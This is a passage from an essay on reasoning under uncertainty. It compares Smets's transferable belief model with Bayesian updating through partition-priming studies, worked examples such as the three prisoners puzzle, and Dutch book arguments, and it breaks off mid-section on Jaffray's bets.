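Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had already tested the idea in 2003 by wording one question in two ways. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no. "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online, randomly assigning each person to one wording for all the questions. An equal split between "yes" and "no" would give 50% for every question.

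| Event | Median, yes-or-no wording | Median, full-list wording | Equal shares over the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 24% | 15% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 20% | 15% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets one of 10 offers among 100 applicants | 70% | 50% | 10% |

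The medians differ in the predicted direction in every row, including the fourth, where the full list should raise the answer. Ding and Feldman found reliable differences for all the events except IBM's share price, though most of the effects were smaller than in the original 2003 study. In that study, 23% of people given the yes-or-no wording preferred a $50 bet on General Motors' share price to a certain $10, compared with 11% of those given the other wording. The replication used IBM, and the figures were 21% and 24%, so it did not support an effect on choices.

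Depending on the event, between 30% and 50% of the people given the full-list wording answered within five points of the equal-shares figure in the last column. The yes-or-no wording had less effect, and at most 20% of its readers answered near 50%. The job applicant example is closest to the hiring case. Participants read part of a recommendation letter that described the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Both groups had the same letter and the same number of offers, but their medians differed by 20 points. Smets could justify two prices when two decisions call for different stakes, but both groups were judging the same event.

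The effect persists in markets. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues found clear evidence of it in a laboratory experiment and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football, and evidence consistent with it in markets where traders bet on economic statistics (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, 2013). Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes their horse-racing data, which covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001. Bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they leaned towards equal chances for every horse.

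In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's probability judgments depended on how the possibilities were grouped, even when they gave a lowest and highest probability instead of a single number.

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, proposed correcting experts' answers afterwards. They modelled each stated probability as a weighted average of the expert's real opinion, an equal share for each listed outcome, and the influence of answers to earlier questions. Leaving out the earlier answers, suppose a director thinks a pass is 80% likely and equal shares have a weight of 0.3. On a form listing "pass" and "fail", the director would give a pass 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.71. On a form listing 2, 3 and 4, the two passing scores would add up to 0.7 × 0.8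 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.76. A company with both answers could divide the gap of 0.05 by the difference between 2/3 and 1/2 to get the weight of 0.3, then use it to calculate the original 80%.

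## What happens when some scores are ruled out

Unlike regrouping the scores, learning that one score is impossible adds information about the candidate, and it can lead two people who began with the same bets to bet differently. In the examiner example, a fair coin chose whether A or B marked the candidate. A would give a score of 1, and B would give 2 or 3. A reliable source now reports that the score isn't 3. How likely is it that the score is 1, and so that A marked the candidate?

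### Three answers to the same news

Let t be the chance that examiner B, if the coin chose B, gave a 2. Before the news, score 1 has probability 1/2, score 2 has t/2 and score 3 has (1 − t)/2. The news removes score 3, and rescaling gives score 1 a probability of

(1/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = 1/(1 + t).

A Bayesian who gives B's two scores equal shares sets t = 1/2 and gets a probability of 2/3 for score 1. Someone who keeps every distribution that fits the evidence lets t run from 0 to 1. The probability of score 1 then ranges from 1/2, if B always gives a 2, to 1, if B always gives a 3, and the probability of score 2 is between 0 and 1/2.

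The TBM does not use t. It moves the mass of 1/2 on {2, 3} to {2}, so the belief in each remaining score is 1/2. The formula gives the same number when t = 1, as if B could only have given a 2. This is the lowest probability in the set for score 1, but the highest for score 2. Before the news, the beliefs equalled the lowest probabilities, but now the belief in score 2 is higher than its lowest probability. Smets thought that the difference between his theory and a theory of lower probabilities became obvious here.

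The methods differ in how much of the half on {2, 3} they keep once 3 is ruled out. Equal shares keep half of it, Dempster's conditioning keeps all of it, and the geometrical rule keeps none. Smets derived the last two in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (1993). The geometrical rule counts only the masses that already excluded 3. Only the mass on {1} did, so the belief in score 1 becomes 1. Smets thought that Dempster's conditioning was for a person who learns that the score isn't 3, and that the geometrical rule finds what share of the belief that already supported "not 3" also supported score 1.

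Smets justified assigning the whole half to {2} by the principle of minimal commitment. In the TBM, new evidence can move a mass only to subsets of the set it was on. Among all the moves that make a 3 impossible, Dempster's conditioning gives the least committed result. Any part of the half that didn't go to {2} would have to go to the empty set, which would treat it as conflicting with the new evidence. The rule is still a benchmark for newer theories. *Updating Uncertain Evidence* (Manes, 2026) adds an updating procedure to a model that combines belief masses with a logic of evidence, and shows that the procedure reproduces Dempster's conditioning for suitable choices.

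The two numbers also result from doing the same arithmetic in a different order. If you rescale within each examiner's branch first, A's branch contains only score 1 and B's branch, without the 3, contains only score 2, so weighting the branches by the coin gives 1/2 and 1/2. If you rescale once, across both branches, and scores 2 and 3 had equal shares, B's branch loses half its weight and score 1 gets 2/3. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) studies this kind of choice in general and reports that the Monty Hall problem has two solutions, depending on how one groups the steps of the calculation. In its example of a medical test with an unclear result, rescaling once for both possible results makes illness more probable than rescaling separately for each.

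Smets and Kennes (1994) used a murder story with the same structure as the examiner example, and *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) retells it. A mafia boss tosses a fair coin to decide who will kill Mr Jones. He sends Mary on heads and either Peter or Paul on tails, and nobody knows how he chooses between the two men. After the murder, Peter turns out to have an alibi that rules him out. Mary corresponds to score 1, Paul to score 2 and Peter to score 3. A Bayesian who had given Peter and Paul a probability of 1/4 each is now 2/3 sure that Mary did it, while a follower of Smets believes it to degree 1/2.

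### Whether the news is evidence about the coin

In Smets's view, ruling out a 3 gives no reason to change one's belief about how the coin landed, because the coin was fair and the news concerns only what B might have done. A Bayesian replies that "not 3" was certain if A marked the candidate and only possible if B did, so it makes A more likely. Suppose the coin sends 50 of 100 candidates to each examiner and B gives 20 of them a 3. Without those 20, 80 candidates remain, and A marked 50 of them. If B gives any 3s, A marked more than half of the remaining candidates.

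If the source had said that the score was a 3, A couldn't have marked the candidate, and a follower of Smets would have lowered the belief in score 1 from 1/2 to 0. Because the source said that it wasn't a 3, the belief stays at 1/2. Asking whether the score is a 3 can therefore lower this belief but never raise it, and a bookmaker can exploit that. For a Bayesian with equal shares, the probability of score 1 falls to 0 if the score is a 3 and rises to 2/3 if it isn't. These answers have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so the expected probability is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which is the starting probability.

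Smets addressed the Bayesian criticism in his 1993 paper. He wrote that strict Bayesians assume a joint probability for the answer and the source of the evidence, but the evidence supplies only the probability of the source. Bayes' rule can then give only upper and lower limits. He concluded that the only way to avoid the criticism is to reject the "Bayesian dogma" that a probability exists on every space. Without a probability that the score is a 3, there is no average for the belief to match.

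That is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose we learn B's habits and find that t is 0.3. A follower of Smets then assigns masses to single scores and, after learning that the score is not 3, prices a $1 ticket on score 1 at 1/1.3, or 77 cents. The price is above 50 cents for every t below 1. Without knowing B's habits, the same person prices the ticket at exactly 50 cents, even though they know that learning those habits could raise the price but not lower it.

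### A general fact or a fact about this case

Smets used an example to distinguish two kinds of new information. A circuit has failed, and you have some belief about whether it came from factory A or factory B, because B's circuits are of lower quality. You then learn that A paints its circuits green and B paints its circuits white or pink. As far as you know, colour has nothing to do with failure, so your belief that the broken circuit is green equals your belief that it came from A.

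In one version, you learn that B painted none of the circuits in this equipment pink. Any circuit from B must then be white, and nobody disputes that the belief in A should stay the same. A Bayesian who had spread probability over three colours would start over and spread it over two instead. In the other version, a reliable sensor that can only tell pink from other colours reports that the broken circuit isn't pink. Smets thought that the belief in A should stay the same here too. He accepted that ordinary Bayesian conditioning would be correct if somebody had drawn the circuit at random, but nobody had chosen it that way.

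He noted that this requirement almost determines the rule for conditioning. In the examiner example it means that

bel(score 1, after the news) = bel({1, 3}) − bel({3}) = 1/2 − 0 = 1/2.

Smets's argument is weaker for the sensor than for the factory. Even if colour has no bearing on failure, it depends strongly on which factory made the circuit. Every circuit from A passes the sensor's test, but a pink circuit from B would fail it. Passing is therefore evidence for A, whether or not anyone drew the circuit at random.

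The effect of Peter's alibi depends on whether the Godfather could have chosen him. If Peter spent the whole month in prison and the Godfather knew it, the Godfather could only have chosen Paul on tails, so t = 1 and everyone gives Mary 1/2. If Peter was available and the police learned only later that he had spent the evening with a judge, a Bayesian who began by splitting the probability of tails equally between Peter and Paul should give Mary 2/3.

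Voorbraak drew a similar distinction for sets of probabilities, between conditioning and constraining. In the examiner example, conditioning gives score 1 a range from 1/2 to 1. Constraining keeps only the distributions that already gave the news a probability of 1. Only t = 1 remains, so score 1 gets exactly 1/2, as in the TBM. Voorbraak argued that constraining mainly reduces ignorance, while conditioning mainly reduces uncertainty and can even increase ignorance. Ignorance increases in the examiner example because the probability of score 1 was exactly 1/2 before the news and is a range after conditioning.

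The 1/2 can also be the probability of a claim about what would have happened otherwise. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) studies sentences such as "if the score weren't 3, it would be 1", which is true if the score is 1 in all the closest situations where it isn't 3. The paper shows that updated belief functions give the probabilities of these sentences, and that Bayesian updates do so only in a highly restricted case. Suppose the closest alternative to a 3 from examiner B is a 2 from B. The sentence is then true exactly when A marked the candidate, so its probability is 1/2 whatever t is. This is a different quantity from the probability that the candidate has a 1 given the source's report, which is about the actual score.

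Some Bayesians also want to revise differently when learning that something is true changes your view of how it came to be true. Ordinary conditioning is rigid, which means that it makes "not 3" certain and leaves the ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 2 unchanged. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues against this rigidity in such cases. "Not 3" may be true because A gave a 1 or because B gave a 2. Someone who learns it by discovering that B's form has no box for a 3 should raise the probability of a 2 relative to a 1, and with t = 1 the two become equal.

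### The three prisoners

In the examiner example, Smets's defence was that the news is irrelevant to the coin. In the three prisoners puzzle, Dempster's conditioning changes a belief even though the news seems irrelevant to it. The authorities have chosen one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random to be executed. Prisoner a points out to the jailer that at least one of the others will go free and asks for the name of one who will. The jailer truthfully answers that b will be freed. The question is whether a is now more likely to die.

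Let q be the chance that the jailer names b when a is the one to be executed, so that both b and c would be true answers. If c is to be executed, the jailer has to name b. The probability that a will die is therefore

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

If the jailer has no preference, q is 1/2 and a's probability of dying is 1/3, as it was before. *Probability and Ambiguity* (2024) gives the same answer for Martin Gardner's version, in which the governor pardons one of the three. Prisoner A's chance of a pardon stays at 1/3 and C's rises to 2/3. If nobody knows anything about the jailer's preference, q can be anything from 0 to 1, so a's probability of dying can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

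Zhou and Feng worked out the TBM's answer on a frame that includes what the jailer says. One third of the mass lies on the pair "a dies and the jailer names b" and "a dies and the jailer names c", because nothing indicates which name the jailer would choose if a dies. Another third lies on "b dies and the jailer names c", and the last on "c dies and the jailer names b". When the jailer names b, the first third moves to "a dies and the jailer names b", and the second conflicts with the jailer's answer. After rescaling, the belief that a will die is 1/2. Including the jailer's answers in the frame doesn't prevent the mistake people make when they simply cross out b.

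If the jailer had named c, the belief would also have become 1/2, so prisoner a can predict that it will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer answers. But 1/2 is correct after the answer b only if the jailer always names b when free to choose, and after the answer c only if the jailer always names c when free to choose, so it cannot be correct for both answers.

A follower of Smets can fairly say that the Bayesian's 1/3 also depends on an unchecked assumption about the jailer. Zhou and Feng proved that, with their prior added to the TBM, conditioning the beliefs and then computing betting probabilities gives the same result as conditioning the betting probabilities directly. If the prior gives "a dies and the jailer names b" and "a dies and the jailer names c" 1/6 each, and the other two outcomes 1/3 each, the betting probability that a will die stays at 1/3. But that prior already assumes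 that the jailer has no preference between naming b and c.

The puzzle also shows that the Bayesian's 2/3 in the examiner example depends on how the score of 3 was ruled out. The figure is right if someone asked whether the score was a 3 and was truthfully told no. Suppose instead that an informant who knows the score agreed to name one of the scores 2 and 3 that the candidate did not get, choosing by a coin toss if both were wrong. If examiner B's probability is split equally between 2 and 3, the informant names 3 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 when the score is 1, and 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 when it is 2, counting the probability of each score. The Bayesian then gives score 1 a probability of 1/2, as Smets did.

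*Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows more generally that almost any rule for revising beliefs is consistent with Bayesian updating if one may treat the news as a message and choose freely how it came about. The paper calls this result "anything goes". A Bayesian therefore needs a definite account of how the news arrived. This is easy to give in most hiring cases, because the company knows whether it asked about a 3 or the informant chose what to mention.

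### One set of masses, two Bayesian answers

If the way news arrives matters, two situations with the same masses may call for different beliefs. Kathryn Laskey gave such a pair in *Belief in Belief Functions* (1987). A spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack at dawn, but she may be unable to tell. She reports in one of two codes, chosen at random, with probability 1/3 for code 1 and 2/3 for code 2. You receive the word "banana", which means "unable to tell" in code 1 and "no attack" in code 2. The masses are then 2/3 on "no attack" and 1/3 on the whole frame, "attack or no attack".

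Laskey then changed code 1 so that "banana" stands both for "no attack" and for "unable to tell". If the spy used code 1, the word again leaves both answers open, so the masses are the same as before. Suppose you initially thought the spy was as likely to find "no attack" as to be unable to tell. In the original case, the odds that she found "no attack" are 2/3 to 1/3, or 2 to 1. In the altered case, she would have sent "banana" in either code if she had found "no attack", so the odds are 1 to 1/3, or 3 to 1. The word doubles any prior odds in the original case and triples them in the altered one.

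Someone who keeps every possible prior can't tell the cases apart by the limits on the odds alone. The odds can be anything from zero upwards before and after the message, although each distribution moves further in the altered case.

Laskey attributed the dispute to different views of unspecified probabilities. A Bayesian thinks we should accept any conclusion that holds however the missing probabilities are filled in. A defender of belief functions sees no reason to accept conclusions from a model that it makes no sense to specify. In the examiner example, learning "not 3" raises the probability of score 1 for every t below 1. Accepting this conclusion requires only thinking that B might have given a 3, without knowing t. A follower of Smets also thinks B might have given a 3, since the plausibility of a 3 was 1/2.

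Laskey describes Glenn Shafer's test for choosing between the theories. Shafer, who developed Arthur Dempster's mathematics into a theory of evidence, suggested using probability when known chances produce the truth and belief functions when chance determines what the evidence means. Bjorndahl (2025) takes up the second kind of problem in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, pointing out that Bayesian conditioning assumes we know exactly what we have learned, and showing that uncertainty about how to interpret evidence leads naturally to a belief function.

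The examiner example is an odd case for belief functions by Shafer's test, because the coin helped to produce the score. We can get the same masses from a coin that affects only the meaning of a note. Suppose an assessor writes "1" if the score is 1 and "2 or 3" otherwise, then encodes the message in one of two codes chosen by a fair coin. The note you receive means "1" in one code and "2 or 3" in the other, so the masses are again 1/2 on {1} and 1/2 on {2, 3}.

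Suppose a Bayesian thought the three scores equally likely before the note arrived. The note was equally probable under each score, so each still has probability 1/3. On learning that the score isn't 3, the Bayesian gives scores 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each, which here is also Smets's answer. The masses are the same as in the examiner example, so you can't tell from them which case you are in.

### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

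Dempster's conditioning can also turn ignorance into an apparently well-founded probability, as Andrew Gelman showed in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip* (2006). You know that a coin in the air is fair, but you know nothing about who will win a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. A source you trust completely then tells you that the coin will land heads if and only if the boxer wins. The painted coin in Roger White's puzzle has the same structure.

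| Method | Heads, before | Boxer wins, before | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution with equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every distribution that fits the evidence | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| TBM, from belief to plausibility | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

The single distribution gives the coin and the fight the same probabilities, so the news changes neither. With the full set, the news makes the probability of heads as unknown as the probability that the boxer wins. In the TBM, half the mass was on "heads, whoever wins" and half on "tails, whoever wins". The news moves these halves to "heads and the boxer wins" and "tails and the wrestler wins", so the belief that the boxer will win rises from 0 to 1/2. Gelman objected to the results in the last two rows. He thinks the set lets ignorance about the fight spread too far, and that belief functions reduce to a simple Bayesian model.

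The same collapse happens in the examiner example. Before the news, score 2 had a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2, and the gap reflected the fact that nobody knew how B chooses. After the news, both are 1/2, although nobody has learned anything about how B chooses. The full set still reflects that ignorance, since its probability for score 1 ranges from 1/2 to 1. How B chooses still matters after a 3 is ruled out, because it affects how likely it is that B marked the candidate. A defender of Smets can say that B's choice no longer matters, but that is true only of which score B gave.

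### Turning plausibilities into probabilities

In the examiner example, conditioning the pignistic probabilities gives score 1 a probability of 2/3, whereas conditioning the masses first gives 1/2. Cobb and Shenoy thought this showed that the pignistic formula was wrong. In their view, it adds a random choice between Peter and Paul that nobody reported. They preferred the plausibility transformation, which Smets's linearity axiom rules out:

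P(x) = pl({x}) / sum of the plausibilities of all single answers.

Each score in the examiner example has a plausibility of 1/2, so each gets a probability of 1/3. If we then drop score 3 and rescale, scores 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. If we instead condition the masses before computing probabilities, scores 1 and 2 both have a plausibility of 1/2, so their probabilities are also 1/2. The order makes no difference, by a theorem that Voorbraak proved in 1989 for Dempster's rule of combination in general. Conditioning on "not 3" is the special case where we combine the masses with a mass of 1 on {1, 2}.

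The order matters because people act while they are still learning. Cobb and Shenoy rejected Smets's separation of belief from betting, arguing that decisions and inferences are interleaved because a decision changes what there is to be uncertain about.

But the plausibility transformation has a serious defect. Before the news, it gives score 1 a probability of 1/3, although a fair coin gave it 1/2 and the belief in it is also 1/2. In the murder story, it gives Mary a probability of only 1/3, even though the coin toss had an even chance of choosing her. A pignistic probability, by contrast, always lies between the belief and the plausibility. The defect didn't trouble Cobb and Shenoy, because they rejected the reading of beliefs and plausibilities as limits on a probability, a reading that conflicts with Dempster's rule. But the objection doesn't depend on that reading, because the probability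 of 1/2 comes directly from the coin.

Smets gave a more extreme example with 70 possible answers. The first has a mass of 0.30, the second has 0.01, and the remaining 0.69 lies on the set of all answers except the first. The pignistic probability of the first answer is 0.30 and that of the second is 0.02. Under the plausibility transformation, the first answer has a probability of only about 0.006, although 30% of the belief supports it alone, and the second is more than twice as likely. Cobb and Shenoy accepted the ranking and defended it by considering what happens when many independent sources supply the same masses.

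The transformation works in the coded note example because the plausibility of each score equals the probability of receiving that note if the score is the true one. The result is therefore the same as from Bayes' theorem with equal prior probabilities. In the examiner example, however, the masses describe how the score came about, and equal priors for the three scores contradict the probabilities given by the coin.

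The plausibility transformation's result also depends on how one lists the scores, even for the part of the belief that comes from the coin. It gives A 1/2 if the list is "A marked the candidate, B marked the candidate", 1/3 if the list is the three scores, and 1/4 if the company divides score 3 into "3 minus" and "3 plus". The pignistic probability stays at 1/2.

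## Dutch books against the transferable belief model, and the replies

A follower of Smets changes the price of a bet when the list of possible answers changes. After learning something new, they may also set prices that differ from those they would get by conditioning their old prices. A bookmaker could try to profit from either habit. Smets held that neither allows a Dutch book, and whether he was right depends largely on whether the bookmaker has to offer all the bets at once.

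Suppose you set prices as Smets recommends, and will buy or sell any ticket at its pignistic probability.

### One list at one moment

In the examiner example, your prices for $1 tickets on scores 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Let a bookmaker choose how many tickets you hold on each score, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with negative numbers for tickets you have sold. If the score is 1, you gain

s₁ − (s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/4),

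and for the other scores s₂ or s₃ replaces the leading s₁. If you weight the three gains by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and add them up, the total is zero whatever the bookmaker chose. The gains therefore can't all be negative, and no Dutch book exists.

The same proof works for any pignistic probabilities. Every score that the evidence leaves possible receives a share of some mass, so its probability is above zero. A loss on one score therefore requires a gain on another, and the bookmaker can't even arrange bets on which you sometimes lose and never win.

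Other prices for a vague report don't have this protection. In the utility theory of Denœux and Shenoy (2020), a cautious person told "2 or 3" may value each of two $1 tickets, one on score 2 and one on score 3, at 30 cents. If that person will also sell at 30 cents, a bookmaker can buy both tickets for 60 cents, sell the person a ticket on the pair for $1, and keep 40 cents. To avoid this loss, the prices at which someone will both buy and sell must add up to $1 over the two scores, so if they are equal, each is 50 cents.

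### Two prices for a pass

Suppose the report is "2, 3 or 4" and the pass mark is 3. If you list the possibilities as the three scores, you value a ticket that pays $6 for a pass at $4. If you list them as "pass" and "fail", you value it at $3. A bookmaker who could sell you the ticket for $4 and buy it back for $3 would make $1 whatever the score.

Smets and Kennes replied that the bets on offer determine the betting frame, and that you must settle the frame before you accept any bet. If every bet concerns passing, you use "pass, fail" and refuse to pay $4. If any bet separates a 3 from a 4, you use the three scores and refuse to sell for $3. Either way, a single list of probabilities covers every bet on offer, so the proof above applies.

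P. Garbolino suggested a Dutch book against the transferable belief model. Exactly one of two unread propositions, A1 and A2, is true, and so is exactly one of three others, B1, B2 and B3. You value a $1 ticket on A1 at 50 cents and buy it for 45, and you value a $1 ticket on "B2 or B3" at 67 cents and buy it for 60. You then learn that A1 is true exactly when B1 is. Exactly one of your tickets must now win, so you have paid $1.05 for $1. Smets and Kennes replied that someone who knows of the link would refuse one of the tickets, but in Garbolino's example you bought both before you knew.

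A better answer is that this isn't a Dutch book, because the bookmaker profits by knowing of a link that you don't. A Dutch book has to work for a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor. As far as you knew when you bought the tickets, both could win. A Bayesian who gave equal probabilities within each group and treated the groups as independent would have bought them too. The pass ticket is a harder case, because you know from the start that a pass means a 3 or a 4.

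The reply doesn't stop the bookmaker from spreading the offers over time. On Monday the bookmaker mentions only passes, and you sell a pass ticket for $3. On Tuesday the company announces that the salary will depend on the exact score, the bookmaker offers bets on each score, and you buy a pass ticket for $4. You have lost $1 without learning anything about the candidate. Remembering Monday's ticket doesn't help, because once the individual scores are listed you expect to pay out $4 on it. You therefore already expect to lose $1, and buying the second ticket only makes that loss certain.

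You could avoid this by starting with a fine enough list, but on Monday you would have to guess which bets anyone might offer later. You could also keep Monday's probability of 1/2 for a pass and divide it equally between 3 and 4. That protects you, but it departs from Smets's formula, which gives each score on Tuesday's list 1/3. With either remedy, you choose one probability distribution and keep it, as a Bayesian does.

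The bookmaker's profit on a $1 ticket can't exceed the gap between the belief and the plausibility, but by Wilson's result, a bookmaker who controls the lists can come as close to that limit as they like. On the report "2 or 3", the two lists that gave prices of 10 and 90 cents for score 2 would cost you 80 cents. In the examiner example, you lose nothing on score 1, because its belief and plausibility are both 1/2.

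Smets proposed using these same pairs of prices to measure beliefs. In an example from Smets and Kennes, someone sets a price of 4/9, or 44 cents, on a ticket that pays $1 if John comes tonight. The interviewer then splits "John will come" into two answers, according to whether some unrelated and unknown proposition is true. The person prices $1 tickets on these answers at 7/27 each, or 52 cents together. The prices imply masses of 2/9 on "John will come", 3/9 on "John will not come" and 4/9 on the pair. They would also let the interviewer buy the original ticket for 44 cents and sell it back in two pieces for 52. An interviewer who wants only the measurement can avoid taking the money by carrying out just one of the bets, chosen at random.

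### Tickets before and after the news

The other source of loss is learning. In the examiner example, suppose a reliable source will say on Tuesday whether the score is a 3. On Monday you buy three tickets at your pignistic prices:

- $12 for a ticket that pays $24 if the score is 1
- $4 for a ticket that pays $16 if the score is 3
- $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the score isn't 3

If the source says that the score isn't 3, you move the mass on {2, 3} to {2}, and score 1 has a betting probability of 1/2. You are then willing to sell a ticket that pays $24 if the score is 1 for $12.

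| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of Monday's tickets | −$19 | −$19 | −$19 |
| Payouts on Monday's tickets | +$28 | +$4 | +$16 |
| Price you get for Tuesday's ticket | +$12 | +$12 | no sale |
| Payout you owe on Tuesday's ticket | −$24 | $0 | no sale |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |

You lose $3 in every case, which is 1/8 of the $24 ticket.

The tickets on scores 1 and 3 together cost $16 and pay $24 if the score is 1, nothing if it is 2 and $16 if it is 3. They amount to a bet on score 1, at a probability of 2/3, that is refunded if the score is 3. If you then learn that the score isn't 3, you sell that bet for $12 and lose $4. The ticket on "not 3" only spreads this loss so that you lose the same amount whatever the score.

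In general, let q be your price for a $1 ticket with this refund if the news turns out false, r your price once you know the news is true, and P the pignistic probability of the news. The bookmaker can win

(q − r) × P

for certain, here (2/3 − 1/2) × 3/4 = 1/8. If r is larger than q, the bookmaker reverses every trade. No such profit is available if the news leaves the same fraction of every set that carries mass, not counting sets it excludes altogether, because then q and r are equal. A report of a single certain interval always meets this condition. In the examiner example, "not 3" leaves all of {1} but only half of {2, 3}.

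The bookmaker can pay you 50 cents for making each of these trades, which answers the objection that you were indifferent to them and could have declined. You then strictly prefer every trade and still lose $1 if the score is 1 or 2, and $1.50 if it is 3. The proof in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) uses a similar device, in which the bookmaker gives up part of the certain profit to make the bettor prefer each step.

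### Smets's reply and Snow's book

In 1993 Smets published *No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM*, which he described in his list of publications as solving the problem of dynamic decision making with belief functions. Paul Snow nevertheless published a Dutch book against the model in 1998. Zhou and Feng cite Snow for the view that the model is vulnerable because it separates betting from believing. The computer scientist Simon Parsons, who had discussed Snow's work in a book, later posted a correction with a message from Smets. Smets wrote that the problem "had already been described and solved" in the 1993 paper.

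Smets and Kennes replied in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of conditional bet. In what they called hypothetical conditioning, a bet on score 1 is void if the score turns out to be 3, so you condition the pignistic probabilities and get 2/3. In factual conditioning, you know that the score isn't 3, so you condition the masses before computing the pignistic probabilities and get 1/2.

They drew support from Frank Ramsey, whose "Truth and Probability" is the source of the Dutch book argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ramsey noted that the odds you would now accept on P, in a bet that counts only if Q is true, need not match your belief in P after learning Q, because learning Q might change your whole system of beliefs for psychological reasons. For Smets, the change is in the masses and follows a rule.

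The next claim in the reply is that no collection of bets can treat a fact as unknown in some bets and known in others, because once you know a fact you know it for every bet. This is true of bets offered at the same time. But in the table you buy three tickets while the fact is unknown and sell one after learning it, and you are right to treat the fact differently on the two days. The reply therefore rules out the Dutch book only if the bookmaker must make every trade on the same day.

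The three prisoners puzzle allows a simpler Dutch book. Before the jailer speaks, your price for a ticket that pays $6 if prisoner a dies is $2. After the jailer names b or c as one who will go free, Dempster's conditioning raises your price to $3, whichever name you hear. A bookmaker can therefore buy the ticket from you for $2 before the jailer answers and sell it back for $3 afterwards, making $1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know the answer or offer any bet with a refund. The choice of betting frame doesn't explain the loss either, since the prices are the same on the frame "a dies, a lives".

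You could try to protect yourself by looking ahead. In the examiner example, you can foresee on Monday that Tuesday's news may lead you to sell for $12 a ticket that, at your Monday prices, would be worth $16 given that news. The news has a 3/4 chance of coming, so you would pay up to 3/4 × $4 = $3 on Monday to stop yourself from trading on Tuesday. You could instead allow for the sale and pay only 3/4 × $12 = $9 for the ticket on score 1, but a fair coin gives that ticket an even chance of paying $24. You could also refuse to sell on Tuesday for less than $16. You would then be safe, but you would be betting like a Bayesian who started with equal shares, and your masses would have no effect on your bets.

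### What a loss over time proves

David Lewis wrote the general argument in 1972 as a course handout, which later appeared as *Why conditionalize?* (2010). Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 with Lewis's permission. It shows that if you announce any rule other than Bayesian conditioning for revising your probabilities, a bookmaker who knows the rule can be sure of winning from you. The bookmaker needs to know the rule because the sizes of Monday's tickets depend on Tuesday's price.

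In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Howson took this to limit what the argument proves. Ian Hacking had pointed out in 1967 that new prices are safe from a Dutch book as long as they are probabilities, however you arrived at them. Howson agreed that nothing is wrong with the new prices themselves, and that the trouble comes only from following a rule fixed beforehand. If someone decides on Tuesday, without any plan, that score 1 is worth 1/2, the bookmaker can't prepare for it on Monday. This doesn't help a follower of Smets, because accepting the theory means accepting its rule in advance.

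Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos went further, arguing that conditioning isn't the only rational way to revise beliefs and that a person may sometimes be right to depart from it. A loss over time may not always reveal a fault. Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of book to defend a principle he called Reflection, which says that if you suppose you will later believe something to degree r, you should now believe it to degree r on that supposition. But someone who plans to drink this evening may expect to feel certain later of being able to drive home, and shouldn't share that confidence now.

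Philosophers therefore want to know which of these books to take seriously. Rachael Briggs proposed a test meant to dismiss the book for Reflection and keep the one for conditioning. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test because it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), the book for Reflection needs dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, a person who violates Reflection but updates by conditioning is safe from a sure loss, while anyone who follows another rule can still face one. The drinker's excuse doesn't help a follower of Smets anyway, because that person doesn't doubt Tuesday's judgement.

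Bayesian conditioning is also guaranteed to avoid a Dutch book only when the possible pieces of news exclude one another. In the earlier example, an informant will name one of the scores 2 and 3 that the candidate didn't get. A Bayesian with equal shares who simply conditions on "not 3" or "not 2" raises the probability of score 1 from 1/2 to 2/3 either way. A bookmaker can buy a $6 ticket on score 1 from the Bayesian for $3 beforehand and sell it back for $4 afterwards. A follower of Smets prices the ticket at $3 both times and loses nothing. The Bayesian can avoid the loss by conditioning on the fact that the informant named that score, which leaves the probability at 1/2.

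A Dutch book also doesn't show which of the two prices is wrong. You could keep Tuesday's price of 1/2 for score 1 and change Monday's prices to match. To get 1/2 after "not 3", you have to give scores 1 and 2 equal probabilities on Monday. If you would also price score 1 at 1/2 after "not 2", scores 1 and 3 have to be equal too, so each score gets 1/3. Cobb and Shenoy's plausibility transformation gives these same probabilities. With them, a bookmaker can't exploit Dempster's conditioning over time, but they contradict the fair coin, and Cobb and Shenoy's rule still gives different prices on different lists.

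### Bets that suit belief functions

The Dutch books so far assume that tickets pay according to the true score. In 1989 Jean-Yves Jaffray considered bets in which the parties learn only that the score lies in some set, and a ticket pays only if that information guarantees a win. If they learn that the score is 2 or 3, a ticket on "2 or 3" pays but a ticket on 2 doesn't.

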